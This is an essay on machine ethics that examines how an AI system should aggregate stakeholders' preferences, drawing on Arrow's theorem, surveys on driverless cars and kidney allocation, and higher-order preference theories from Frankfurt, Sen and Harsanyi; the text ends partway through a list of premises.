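# Hyper-preferences and the aggregation of stakeholder values in machine ethics

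## Whose preferences a machine follows, and how they are combined

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines consider morality when they make decisions. Such a machine often acts for many people at once. It may rank patients for scarce organs, or drive a car at a speed that suits its passengers but harms others. Many researchers propose that it follow some combination of its stakeholders' preferences, where stakeholders are the people or groups whose interests or moral views the designer intends to consider.

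Stakeholders disagree, so the designer needs a procedure for combining their preferences into one decision. People also sometimes state preferences that they themselves believe it would be wrong to act on. For example, someone may want smokers at the back of the queue for treatment but believe that a hospital ought not to run its queue that way. The designer then has to choose whether the stated preference or the moral belief goes into the procedure. A hyper-preference, which ranks whole rankings of the options instead of the options themselves, is one formal way to record what such a person endorses.

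### Explicit morals and learned ones

Tolmeijer et al. (2020) survey the field in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* and report that a machine with ethics in its programming is commonly called an "artificial moral agent". They also describe a classification by the philosopher James Moor, in which an implicit ethical agent has no ethics explicitly added to its software, such as a cash machine that always pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent uses ethical knowledge or reasoning when it makes decisions.

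Machine ethics mostly aims at the explicit kind. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) describe a program that moderates a social network and must decide whether to remove a post containing "Napalm Girl", the Vietnam War photograph of a naked child. The program first collects the morally relevant facts about each option: the picture shows a naked child, it documents the horrors of war, and the person shown is still alive. It might combine these into a score for each option, say three points for removal and four for leaving the post up. It then applies a standard of permissibility, for instance that it may take any option with a positive score, and finally chooses among the options that remain.

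Value alignment, as Baum and Slavkovik use the term, is a less direct approach. Developers collect human feedback, typically judgements about which of two outputs is better, and train the system until its behaviour fits that feedback. The finished system need not explicitly represent any moral considerations.

The boundary between learning and explicit rules is not sharp. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) describes a system that learns people's preferences and uses an explicit voting rule to combine them. Its data were 18,254,285 pairwise comparisons between outcomes of dilemmas for autonomous vehicles, made by 1,303,778 people on the Moral Machine website. From each person's comparisons, the system learns a model of that person's preferences over all possible alternatives. When a new dilemma comes up, it works out what the voters would prefer among the available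 options and applies the voting rule.

How common such designs are depends on what counts as social choice. Seth Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, judged that few AI systems built on social choice were in operation and that those few were mainly for research. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik, however, treat training on human feedback as an implicit form of social choice. By that definition the practice is widespread, since developers of large language models routinely train on such feedback, though they rarely state the rule they use to combine many people's judgements.

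### Rankings, profiles and majorities

Social choice theory studies such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the standard framework, which starts from a fixed set of alternatives (policies, candidates, actions) and a fixed group of people. Each person has a preference ranking, which orders the alternatives from better to worse. The ranking must be complete, meaning that it compares every pair of alternatives, and transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A profile is the list of everybody's rankings. An aggregation rule is a function that takes any admissible profile and returns a collective preference.

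The most familiar rule is pairwise majority. It takes the alternatives two at a time and places x above y if more people prefer x to y than the other way round. With two alternatives this works well. With three it can fail, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Take three people with these rankings:

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x | y | z |
| 2 | y | z | x |
| 3 | z | x | y |

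Persons 1 and 3 prefer x to y, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y to z. By transitivity the group should prefer x to z, but persons 2 and 3 prefer z to x. The collective preference is therefore cyclic, with each alternative losing to another by two votes to one, even though each person's ranking is transitive.

This result leaves the machine with no best option to act on. If its designer tries to get around the problem by holding the votes one after another and dropping the loser each time, the order of the votes determines the outcome. If the first vote is between y and z, x wins in the end; if it is between x and y, z wins; and if it is between x and z, y wins.

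It is hard to say how often cycles would cause problems in a real system. If all profiles are equally likely, cycles become more probable as the numbers of people and alternatives increase, and they should be common in large electorates. But real populations are not random draws from all possible opinions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that even small systematic departures from the equal-likelihood assumption can make cycles much rarer.

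### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet had found a fault in one rule. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any rule could do better, and instead of testing candidates he wrote down conditions that a good rule should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them in what has become their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile.
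- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences always become the group's, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of x and y depends only on how people order x and y, and not on where they place some third option.

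Arrow proved that, once there are more than two alternatives, no aggregation rule meets all five.

Each known way out gives up a desirable property. Pairwise majority meets every condition except social ordering. The Borda count, which gives an alternative more points the higher a voter ranks it and adds up the points, never cycles but violates independence. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy example with fifteen voters and four alternatives, z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter then swaps her first and second choices, and her third and fourth. She still prefers x to z, and nobody else's ranking has changed, yet x now beats z by 52 to 51.

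Another option is to weaken the first condition. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles cannot occur if the alternatives can be lined up from left to right so that each person has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. Preferences over tax rates may well fit this pattern. But Arrow wanted a rule that someone could choose before learning what people prefer. A machine's designer also has to fix the rule before she knows the stakeholders' preferences, so she can rely on a restricted domain only if she has good reason to expect one.

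Some economists would prefer to give the aggregation rule more information than rankings. If the rule also took into account how strongly people felt, a minority with strong preferences could outweigh a majority with weak ones. Arrow rejected this because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's, whereas Amartya Sen took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone provide too little information for social decisions.

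Arrow's proof does not specify what the rankings record. He thought of preferences as a mixture of "tastes" in personal consumption and socially directed "values", and the theorem holds for either. However, the appeal of his conditions depends on which is used. He called weak Pareto "not debatable except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". But if everybody ranks x above y when asked, yet believes on moral grounds that y ought to prevail, weak Pareto requires the machine to favour x when applied to the stated rankings, against every stakeholder's moral view, and to favour y when applied to the rankings they endorse.

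### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) divides the decisions a designer makes in basing a machine's ethics on people's views into three kinds: standing (whose views are included), measurement (how the designer finds out what those views are) and aggregation (how the views are combined into one). Traditional social choice theory concentrates on aggregation, but Baum argues that the other two can matter at least as much.

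His example for standing is a self-driving car. One study he cites found that energy use per mile varies by 13 per cent depending on how engineers program such a car. If the car learns its driving style from its occupants, it may well learn to go fast, and the people who breathe the exhaust or live with the changed climate have no say. The exclusion of children and future generations is less visible. About a quarter of humanity is under fifteen, and future generations, who may vastly outnumber everyone now alive, cannot answer a questionnaire. A careless definition of standing can also create a motive for crime. In his 2024 paper, Baum imagines a system that follows the values of everyone currently living, and notes that a faction could then make its values prevail by killing those who disagree.

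People's views are hard to measure partly because people do not seem to have one consistent set of them. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, which found rates from minus 6 per cent, at which later gains count for more than present ones, to infinity, at which later gains count for nothing. Some of that spread comes from differences in what the studies asked about, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the studies' methods.

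He also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that records how she drives will speed, while one that asks her how she thinks she should drive will save energy. Both methods are technically simple, and a designer could claim that either one finds the driver's "true" view. If the designer picks whichever gives the better result, she makes the moral judgement she had hoped to leave to society.

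Instead of measuring people's present views, a highly capable AI could work out what they would want if they could think as well as it does, a proposal known as coherent extrapolated volition. Baum doubts that reflection reliably improves people's morals. He cites the philosopher David Benatar, whose careful reasoning led him to conclude that it is wrong to have children, which implies that humanity should die out. Benatar is only one philosopher, and Baum concedes that nobody knows whether such cases are outliers. Still, the example shows that choosing to measure people's considered views over their present ones is itself contestable.

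Baum adds two problems with aggregation that a ranking hides. First, some people hold values that they refuse to trade against anything. If one person thinks that nobody may ever pollute heavily and another thinks that nobody may ever restrict driving, a system that weighs views by their strength would have to give infinite weight to both sides. Second, a system can have an aggregation rule that nobody chose. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever wrote to it, so the people who wrote most often had the most influence, and they taught it obscenities. Giving each person equal weight might have made its output more decent.

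Baum argues that it is circular for designers to leave these decisions to the AI. A process can reconsider who takes part in it, but the existing participants make that decision. In the United States and elsewhere, for example, women first gained the vote because men voted to give it to them. The argument allows for later correction but rules out a neutral starting point. At best, designers impose fewer of their own values on everyone else, which weakens the approach's main moral attraction, that they would impose none. Baum and Slavkovik go further, arguing that aggregation often hides the moral choices it was supposed to avoid.

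### Five stakeholders and three rules for kidneys

The example below shows how much can depend on measurement alone. Its people, rules and rankings are invented, but its subject is real. In *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning*, Sheraz, Kremer and colleagues set out to learn individual and group preferences about the allocation of kidneys.

A hospital wants a program to allocate donated kidneys, and it considers three rules. Under W, the patient who has waited longest goes first. Under L, the kidney goes where it will add the most years of life. Under B, patients whom others blame for their illness go last. The hospital counts the preferences of five stakeholders, each of whom has two rankings of the rules, from best to worst. Her stated ranking is the one she reports when the hospital asks what she prefers. Her endorsed ranking is the one she wants the hospital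 to act on, given her own moral view.

| Stakeholder | Stated ranking | Endorsed ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B L W | L W B |
| 2 | B L W | B L W |
| 3 | B W L | W L B |
| 4 | L W B | L W B |
| 5 | W L B | W L B |

Only the first and third stakeholders state rankings that differ from the ones they endorse. Both rank B first when asked but believe it should be last, and neither changes her order of L and W. The second stakeholder states and endorses a preference for B, so a designer who uses endorsed rankings does not exclude everyone who wants to penalise patients for their past.

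Pairwise majority gives these results:

| Contest | Stated rankings | Endorsed rankings |
|---|---|---|
| B against L | B wins 3–2 | L wins 4–1 |
| B against W | B wins 3–2 | W wins 4–1 |
| L against W | L wins 3–2 | L wins 3–2 |

Aggregating the five stakeholders' stated rankings gives the collective order BLW, so the hospital penalises the patients whom people blame. Applying the same aggregation rule to the same people's endorsed rankings gives LWB, which puts penalising those patients last.

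Arrow's theorem does not explain the difference, because neither profile produces a cycle. The Borda count, another common rule, would not remove the difference either. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, it gives B 11, L 10 and W 9 on the stated rankings, and L 12, W 11 and B 7 on the endorsed ones, which are the same two orders as before.

Using the endorsed ranking of just one of the two conflicted stakeholders is enough to change the result. If the hospital uses the first stakeholder's endorsed ranking and everyone else's stated one, B loses to both L and W by three votes to two, and the collective ranking is already LWB.

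## How stated moral preferences differ from endorsed ones

In the kidney example, replacing one person's stated ranking with her endorsed one changed the hospital's policy. The example assumed that the hospital had both rankings. A real hospital would have to get them from questionnaires, records of people's choices, or a model that predicts what people would want, and these methods do not all measure the same thing.

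### Four kinds of preference

People often confuse stated and endorsed preferences with two other kinds. A stated preference is the one a person reports, and an endorsed preference is the one she wants others to act on. A revealed preference is the ranking an observer infers from her choices. An informed preference is the ranking she would have if she knew all the relevant facts and thought clearly about them.

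On many questions a person's four rankings will be the same. But any two of them can differ:

| Pair | A case in which they differ |
|---|---|
| Stated and revealed | A man says that he gives no weight to how much a patient drank. Offered sixty pairs of patients, he nearly always picks the lighter drinker. |
| Stated and informed | A woman ranks L, the rule that adds the most years of life, first because she thinks it helps the sickest. If she knew that it tends to favour the young, she would rank W first. |
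| Stated and endorsed | The first stakeholder in the kidney example ranks B first when the hospital asks, but wants the hospital to rank it last. |
| Revealed and informed | A driver buys the car she believes to be the safest. Crash records that she has never seen favour another model. |
| Revealed and endorsed | A clinic manager regularly lets his relatives jump the queue, and thinks that the clinic ought to stop him. |
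| Informed and endorsed | A surgeon knows everything relevant about two patients, one of whom is her daughter. She wants her daughter to have the kidney, and wants the hospital to ignore that wish. |

Surveys often blur the line between stated and revealed preferences. When a participant picks which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, a researcher can treat the response as a choice and infer from many such responses how much weight the participant gives to age or drinking. But no one receives a kidney as a result, so the participant is also just answering a question, like someone who tells a researcher which car she would buy.

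### Informed preferences and coherent extrapolated volition

On a simple full-information theory of value, what is good for a person is whatever she would want if she knew all the relevant facts and made no errors in reasoning about them. This might appeal to a designer because the woman who ranks L first has misunderstood what L does, and a hospital that acts on her answer gives her a policy she would reject if she understood it.

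Vallinder's *Preferences*, an outline for a dissertation on these theories and machine superintelligence, divides the work into finding out what people prefer now, extrapolating to what they would prefer with full information, and combining the results if people still disagree. The extrapolation raises two difficulties. Somebody has to say what counts as full information, and it is unclear in what sense the new preferences still belong to the same person. If learning everything about kidney disease would give an accountant the outlook of a transplant doctor, the resulting preferences might be better, but the accountant could reasonably ask why the hospital calls them his. Some versions of the theory try to avoid this by asking what the informed person would want for her uninformed self, much as a knowledgeable friend gives advice.

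Coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar idea to the whole of humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed it in 2004, wanted a very capable AI to predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. The AI is supposed to act where these extrapolated wishes are coherent, meaning that they agree, and hold back where they conflict.

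Coherent extrapolated volition considers what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The last condition differs in kind from the others because it appeals to people's own views about which of their motives should guide them. Coherent extrapolated volition therefore already combines informed preferences with something close to endorsed ones.

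The surgeon in the table illustrates the reason for such a condition. She has all the facts and has made no mistake in reasoning. She wants her daughter to have the kidney because she loves her, and learning more about her daughter would probably strengthen that wish. She also believes that a hospital ought not to allocate organs according to whom its surgeons love, and full information would not remove either the wish or the belief.

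A defender of full-information theories could say that the surgeon has not thought clearly enough, because a clear thinker would want whatever she believed to be right. This removes the difference between what the surgeon would want and what she believes is right, but only by putting a moral requirement into the definition of clear thinking. A designer who used that definition would have to decide how far moral belief must override love for someone to count as thinking clearly.

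A better reply is that the hospital should ask the surgeon to rank rules instead of patients. She might well put an impartial rule first, and then her informed and endorsed preferences would match. But I don't think this works in general, because a fully informed surgeon also knows which rule will get her daughter the kidney.

Endorsed preferences can rest on false beliefs. Someone may sincerely want the hospital to follow rule B because she thinks heavy drinking causes most kidney failure, when diabetes and high blood pressure are much more common causes. If the hospital adopted her preference, it would be acting on her mistake as well as her moral view. A designer may therefore want to know what people would endorse if they had the facts, which is harder to find out than either an informed or an endorsed preference alone.

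### Conflict, change of mind and noise

When a survey participant gives two inconsistent answers, the inconsistency may reflect a conflict between what she prefers and what she believes people ought to act on. She may also have changed her mind for a reason between the two answers. Or the difference may be noise, caused by tiredness, inattention or having almost no preference between the options.

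If a stakeholder's answers differ because she has changed her mind, the designer can use the newer one. If the difference is noise, the designer can ask more often and use the answer she gives most. Neither method resolves a conflict between her preferences, because she can sincerely keep giving both answers indefinitely. The designer needs to know which of the two she wants the machine to follow, which is a preference about her preferences.

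A survey can look for conflict between what people prefer and what they think is right by asking them about both in one sitting. Asking the same question in at least three sessions helps separate a change of mind from noise. Someone who answers yes, no and no may have changed her mind after the first session, but if she answers yes, no and yes, the second answer looks more like noise.

### Cars that would sacrifice their passengers

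The best-known evidence of conflict comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016. It reports six online surveys about self-driving cars in situations where either the passengers or pedestrians must die. The participants were US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and were not necessarily representative of the country. The researchers excluded the roughly 10% who failed an attention check.

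| Survey | People | What the researchers asked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger or to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% favoured sacrificing the passenger |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it saved one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely would you be to buy each type of car, with a family member on board? | Median 50 out of 100 for the car that protects its passengers, 19 for the one that minimises deaths |
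| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points between algorithms, for how moral they are, for other people's cars and for your own | The car that kills its passenger to save ten got medians of 50, 50 and 33 |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely would you be to buy a car with and without such regulation? | Median 59 without it, 21 with it |

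The third and fourth surveys are the most relevant here because the same people answered both the moral question and the buying question. In the third, participants who imagined a family member beside them still rated the sacrifice above the midpoint for morality (95 per cent confidence interval 54 to 66), but they were much less willing to buy a car that would make it. They had little time to change their minds between the two questions, and noise would have moved answers in both directions, so the gap is a conflict between a preference and a moral view.

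Bonnefon and colleagues call this conflict a social dilemma, in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each person does better still by being the exception. A driver's first choice could be a world in which her car protects her and everyone else's minimises deaths, her second a world in which all cars minimise deaths, and her third one in which every car protects its own passengers. That ranking is consistent, and it conflicts with her moral view only because that view makes no exception for her.

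The surveys are less clear about which ranking people endorse. The fifth and sixth suggest that many participants do not want manufacturers or governments to act on the view they call moral. Even when an algorithm could save ten lives, the confidence interval for agreement with legal enforcement was only 33 to 46 out of 100. Some participants may have thought the government should not make this decision, while others may have been protecting themselves. The questions do not separate these motives, so a designer cannot treat a high morality score as permission to impose the policy. Bonnefon and colleagues also warn that regulation might increase deaths overall if it discouraged people from buying cars that are safer in every other respect.

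*Commentary: The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* argues that the scenarios gave participants only partial information and that the questions about buying do not fully account for people's willingness to buy. It proposes asking people separately how willing they would be to buy each car and how willing they would be for others to buy it. The fourth survey had already included a similar question about other people's cars, and the gap was still there.

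### A smaller gap in Britain and Japan

A later study found much less conflict. Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. Participants said which of four driverless cars they would buy: one that saves the most lives, one that saves its occupants, one that saves pedestrians, or one that chooses at random between occupants and pedestrians. At the end, they said which of these settings they thought every car should have if all cars had to have the same one.

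In the UK, 55.3 per cent of participants thought that all cars should save the most lives, and 45.7 per cent would buy such a car themselves. In Japan, the most popular choice was the car that saves pedestrians, which 54.6 per cent wanted for everyone and 56.9 per cent wanted to buy. The differences between moral and buying answers were statistically significant in both countries, but much smaller than the drop that Bonnefon and colleagues found. When Takaguchi and colleagues put prices on the cars, British participants on average valued saving the most lives about £3,170 more than saving the occupants.

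When participants imagined that a young relative would often ride in the car, the share who would buy the one that saves its occupants rose from 23.4 to 57 per cent in the UK and from 15.6 to 40.2 per cent in Japan. When they imagined the relative as a pedestrian, the share who would buy the car that saves pedestrians rose instead, to 50 per cent in the UK and 74.3 per cent in Japan. This looks like ordinary partiality towards one's own family, which is probably where conflict is most likely. But the researchers did not ask the moral question again with the relative in mind, so we cannot tell from the survey whether people's moral views changed along with their buying preferences.

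I don't think the newer study refutes the older one, because they were done six years apart, in different countries, and with different wording. Bonnefon and colleagues had participants rate their willingness to buy each car, while Takaguchi and colleagues had them pick a favourite, after telling them to imagine that driverless cars cost the same as ordinary ones and were safer. Takaguchi and colleagues also cite a survey of 580 people in China who had no moral preference between saving the most people and saving the occupants, yet would pay more for a car that saved the occupants. How often the conflict occurs seems to depend heavily on whom researchers ask and how.

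These answers all concern imaginary purchases. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, came a little closer to behaviour by putting people through simulated driving dilemmas, and found them surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others. Nobody's life was at stake, which made self-sacrifice easier to choose. Still, people who report a selfish preference on a questionnaire might not act on it, so their conduct may match their moral views even when their stated preferences don't.

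People's moral judgements may also be partly self-serving. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes an earlier experiment in which participants who took the passenger's perspective were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than those who took the pedestrian's. The effect was modest, and most participants favoured sacrificing the passenger even when they imagined being one. Still, a designer who asks people for their moral views may get answers influenced by self-interest.

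### Asking the same moral question again

In several studies, researchers have asked people the same question repeatedly, because a gap between one preference and one moral view would mean little if people's moral answers changed at random from week to week.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) used six dilemmas in which a character could sacrifice one person to save five others. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, and answered again 6 to 8 days later. For the average dilemma, 49 per cent of the 288 participants gave a different rating the second time. Many of those shifts were small, but 14 per cent of participants crossed the midpoint, changing their minds about whether the character should do it.

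The researchers then invited everyone back for a third session and kept 241 people in the analysis. The odds of a second reversal were about five times as high for people who had already reversed once. If participants had changed their minds for good reasons, their new answers should mostly have lasted. The pattern fits the possibility that the second answer was often an anomaly, since a single unusual answer produces one reversal when it appears and another when the person returns to their usual answer.

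Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants whether thinking about or discussing the dilemmas had changed their minds. About 16 per cent said it had on at least one dilemma, and these people accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals. Scores on tests of open-minded and reflective thinking barely predicted who would change. Most of the instability therefore looks like noise, though some reflects real changes of mind. The study provides no evidence about conflict, because the researchers asked only what the person in the dilemma should do, not what participants would prefer.

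Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two invented patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in later sessions. In the controversial cases, participants changed their answer around 10 to 18 per cent of the time. They changed more often when they found a case difficult and when they took longer to decide, which fits the idea that many of the changes happened in close calls. The participant pools were small, with fewer than 50 people.

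*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a later, larger study. The researchers started with 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who passed the attention checks and finished at least three of five sessions. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, each described by eight facts, including their years on the waiting list, drinking, past violent crimes and number of dependent children. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the facts in a new order each time so that participants would not recognise them.

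The researchers measured instability as how often a participant departed from their most common answer to a repeated pair. If a participant saw a pair ten times and chose patient A eight times, their instability was 20 per cent. Average instability ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent. It was lowest where seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and higher where the facts were evenly split.

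### Why an unstable answer need not mean an unstable view

It is tempting to read these figures as the rate at which people change their moral views, but the standard model of such choices shows why that would be a mistake. Keswani and colleagues estimate a weight, β, for each of the eight facts, and assume that the chance of choosing patient A over patient B depends on the weighted differences between them:

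ln(P(A) / P(B)) = β₁(A₁ − B₁) + β₂(A₂ − B₂) + … + β₈(A₈ − B₈)

Here P(A) is the probability of choosing A, and A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values for the first fact. When the right-hand side is zero, the participant is equally likely to choose either patient. If it equals 2, she chooses A about 88 per cent of the time and B about 12 per cent, even if her weights never change. A person with a completely fixed moral view could therefore show an instability of 12 per cent, which is well within the range that the researchers found.

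The researchers did look for changes in the weights themselves. They fitted a separate model to each participant's answers in each session and checked how often the models agreed about new pairs of patients. Some disagreement is inevitable with only sixty answers per model, but this random error should not increase with the time between sessions. Agreement fell slightly as that time increased (a correlation of −0.12), so something besides noise probably contributed a little to the disagreement.

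Even a real shift in the weights is hard to interpret. Participants who gave steadier answers came to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what mattered to them, so that a designer should prefer their later answers, or getting bored and taking shortcuts, so that the earlier ones are better. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the explanation cannot be determined from records of choices, because these leave out people's reasons.

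One type of predictive model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and fitted weights were both unstable than for those whose answers and weights were both stable. The study covered at most two weeks and asked laypeople about invented patients, so it provides little evidence about how a doctor's views might develop over years.

### Stable answers that nobody endorses

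One response to noise is to give more weight to answers that people repeat. Sheraz and colleagues tried this with two sets of answers about kidney allocation, from 30 and 80 participants. They trained models to predict the choices of the whole group, then added a measure of how consistently each participant had answered the repeated questions. In the smaller set, this raised accuracy from 91.53 to 91.74 per cent with one learning method but lowered it from 90.04 to 89.94 per cent with another. In the larger set, the biggest change was a drop from 86.98 to 86.32 per cent.

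Their reason for asking repeatedly is that it makes the answers more likely to reflect deeply held views instead of fleeting judgements. Repetition plausibly reduces noise, but a person can consistently hold a preference that she thinks nobody should act on. The first stakeholder in the kidney example might rank B first every week for a year. A system that trusted stable answers would assign increasing confidence to the conclusion that the hospital should penalise patients for their past, even though she still thought it should not.

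Stable answers therefore cannot be assumed to be endorsed, and none of these studies of repeated answers was designed to detect conflict. At the end of the last session, Keswani and colleagues did ask participants how important each fact had been and how they had made their decisions. These responses can be compared with what can be inferred from their choices, but they do not establish which of their reasons participants would want a hospital to use.

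*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) uses a more promising question. In twenty interviews about kidney allocation, interviewers asked people to imagine making the decisions while also recommending future policies, and to say which facts about patients should and should not count. A larger survey could ask this in every session, alongside the usual choices between pairs of patients. If a man says each time that drinking should not count, but each time picks the lighter drinker when the patients are otherwise alike, tiredness and changes of mind are poor explanations. The hospital would then have good evidence that his stated view conflicts with his choices, but would still have to ask him which he wants it to follow.

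## Preferences about one's own preferences, and why they might have authority

A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences one has or which of them are acted on. For example, someone expresses one when they tell a hospital which of their two conflicting preferences to follow. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, several philosophers and economists described preferences of this kind, or something close to them, while working on different problems, such as free will and the foundations of utilitarianism. Only some of them were thinking about morality.

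### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used higher-order desires to explain what makes a creature a person. Sider defines Frankfurt's terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug. A second-order desire is a desire to have a first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that makes her act, and she has a second-order volition when she wants a particular desire to be her will.

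In *Free Agency*, Gary Watson (1975) adapts an example from Frankfurt that shows the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition. A man wants to crave heroin because he is curious about what the craving is like, but he does not want to act on it. He has a second-order desire without a second-order volition. A machine that treated every second-order desire as an instruction would give him heroin that he does not want to take.

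Frankfurt compared two addicts, each of whom wants to take a drug and also wants to refrain. The unwilling addict wants to act on the desire to refrain. The other addict does not care which desire he acts on, and Frankfurt called anyone like this a wanton. He thought animals and young children are all wantons.

Second-order volitions need not be moral. The unwilling addict may want to quit because the drug is expensive, and Frankfurt accepted that people can form such volitions capriciously.

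Richard Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). In Jeffrey's theory, a person's preferences compare propositions, such as "I smoke tonight" and "I do not smoke tonight". "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is also a proposition, so she can compare it with "I prefer abstaining to smoking". A smoker can therefore prefer smoking to abstaining but also prefer to have the opposite preference.

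Jeffrey's smoker ranks having one preference against having another, while Frankfurt's addict wants a particular one of his existing desires to determine what he does. A woman might be glad to lose her taste for cigarettes but want to go on smoking for as long as she has it. Someone could help her by finding a treatment for the craving, but not by hiding her cigarettes.

### Sen's moral ranking of rankings

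In *Choice, Orderings and Morality* (1974), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a moral ranking of whole preference rankings. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he used this idea to criticise economists for giving each person a single ranking and expecting it to describe her interests, her welfare, her view of what should be done and her actual choices. "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" he asked, in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He thought that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool".

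Sen's example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people who each pursue their own interests both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. The same structure arises when two households have to decide whether to save electricity in a shortage. A household could rank the four outcomes in several ways:

| Ranking | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | Only the other saves | Both save | Neither saves | Only we save |
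| Conditional | Both save | Only the other saves | Neither saves | Only we save |
| Other-regarding | Both save | Only we save | Only the other saves | Neither saves |

If both households act on the self-interested ranking, each does better by using power freely, whatever the other does. So neither saves power, and both get their third choice when they could have had their second. If both act on the other-regarding ranking, both save power and are better off even by the self-interested ranking, which may still be their real preference. If both act on the conditional ranking, each saves power as long as it trusts the other to do the same.

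Sen put the other-regarding ranking morally highest, the conditional one next and the self-interested one last. Naming only the most moral ranking would not have shown that the conditional one is better than the self-interested one. A household that cannot manage the best ranking can still aim for the next. *Amartya Sen’s commitments* (2012) quotes his conclusion that "we need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments".

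*Moral commitment and rational cooperation* (2009) calls this Sen's "meta-ranking" framework. Sen allowed that people could also use it for non-moral purposes, such as expressing a wish that they liked vegetarian food more.

### Harsanyi's two rankings of the same things

In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), the economist John Harsanyi divided people's preferences into subjective and ethical ones, which he later called personal and moral preferences. Harsanyi (1977) explains in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* that personal preferences guide everyday behaviour and usually favour a person's own interests, family and friends. Moral preferences guide people's thinking in the "possibly very rare" moments when they make themselves take an impartial attitude. By definition, these preferences give everyone's interests equal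 weight.

To find her moral preference between two social arrangements, she imagines that she has an equal chance of occupying each position in society. She has to imagine each position with the tastes and circumstances of the person in it. In a passage that Heath (1988) quotes, Harsanyi requires her to judge by the "attitudes, wants, desires, preferences of these people themselves". If U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the n people, she should prefer whichever arrangement has the higher average:

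W = (U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ) / n

Suppose ten people may need a kidney, and others blame two of them for their illness. Rule B puts blamed patients last, which gives the other eight a utility of 6 each and the two blamed patients 0, for an average of 4.8. Rule W goes by waiting time and gives everyone 5. One of the eight would personally prefer B, because she gets 6 instead of 5, but would morally prefer W, because its average is higher. If the blamed patients had a utility of 2 under B, its average would rise to 5.2 and she would morally prefer B too.

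Harsanyi's moral preferences are not higher-order preferences, because they rank the same alternatives as personal preferences. According to *Amartya Sen’s commitments*, Sen objected that this gives no basis for choosing when the two rankings conflict.

Harsanyi also expected everyone's moral preferences to be the same in theory, as long as people agreed about the facts and about how to compare one person's utility with another's. If he was right, a hospital would have no moral disagreement to aggregate. In the kidney example, the stakeholders who endorse LWB and those who endorse WLB would have to disagree about the facts or these comparisons, or someone would have failed to be impartial.

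*Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* gives a reason to doubt that everyone could make the comparison fully. A person imagining another's life may not be able to take on everything that affects how well it goes without becoming someone else. A healthy, sociable accountant can imagine having kidney failure, but may not be able to imagine having it with a completely different temperament and upbringing while still being himself.

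These differences matter when a designer asks which of the four ideas could tell a machine what to do:

| | What the person compares | Moral or personal |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Which of her desires should move her to act | Either |
| Jeffrey | States of having one preference or another | Either |
| Sen | Whole rankings of actions or outcomes | Moral in his main use |
| Harsanyi | The alternatives themselves, seen impartially | Moral by definition |

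A hyper-preference has the form of Sen's ranking of rankings.

### An argument for following higher-order preferences

The case for letting higher-order preferences guide a machine can be set out in three premises:

1. A person can rank the preferences she might act on.
2. That ranking expresses her moral view better than her stated preference does.
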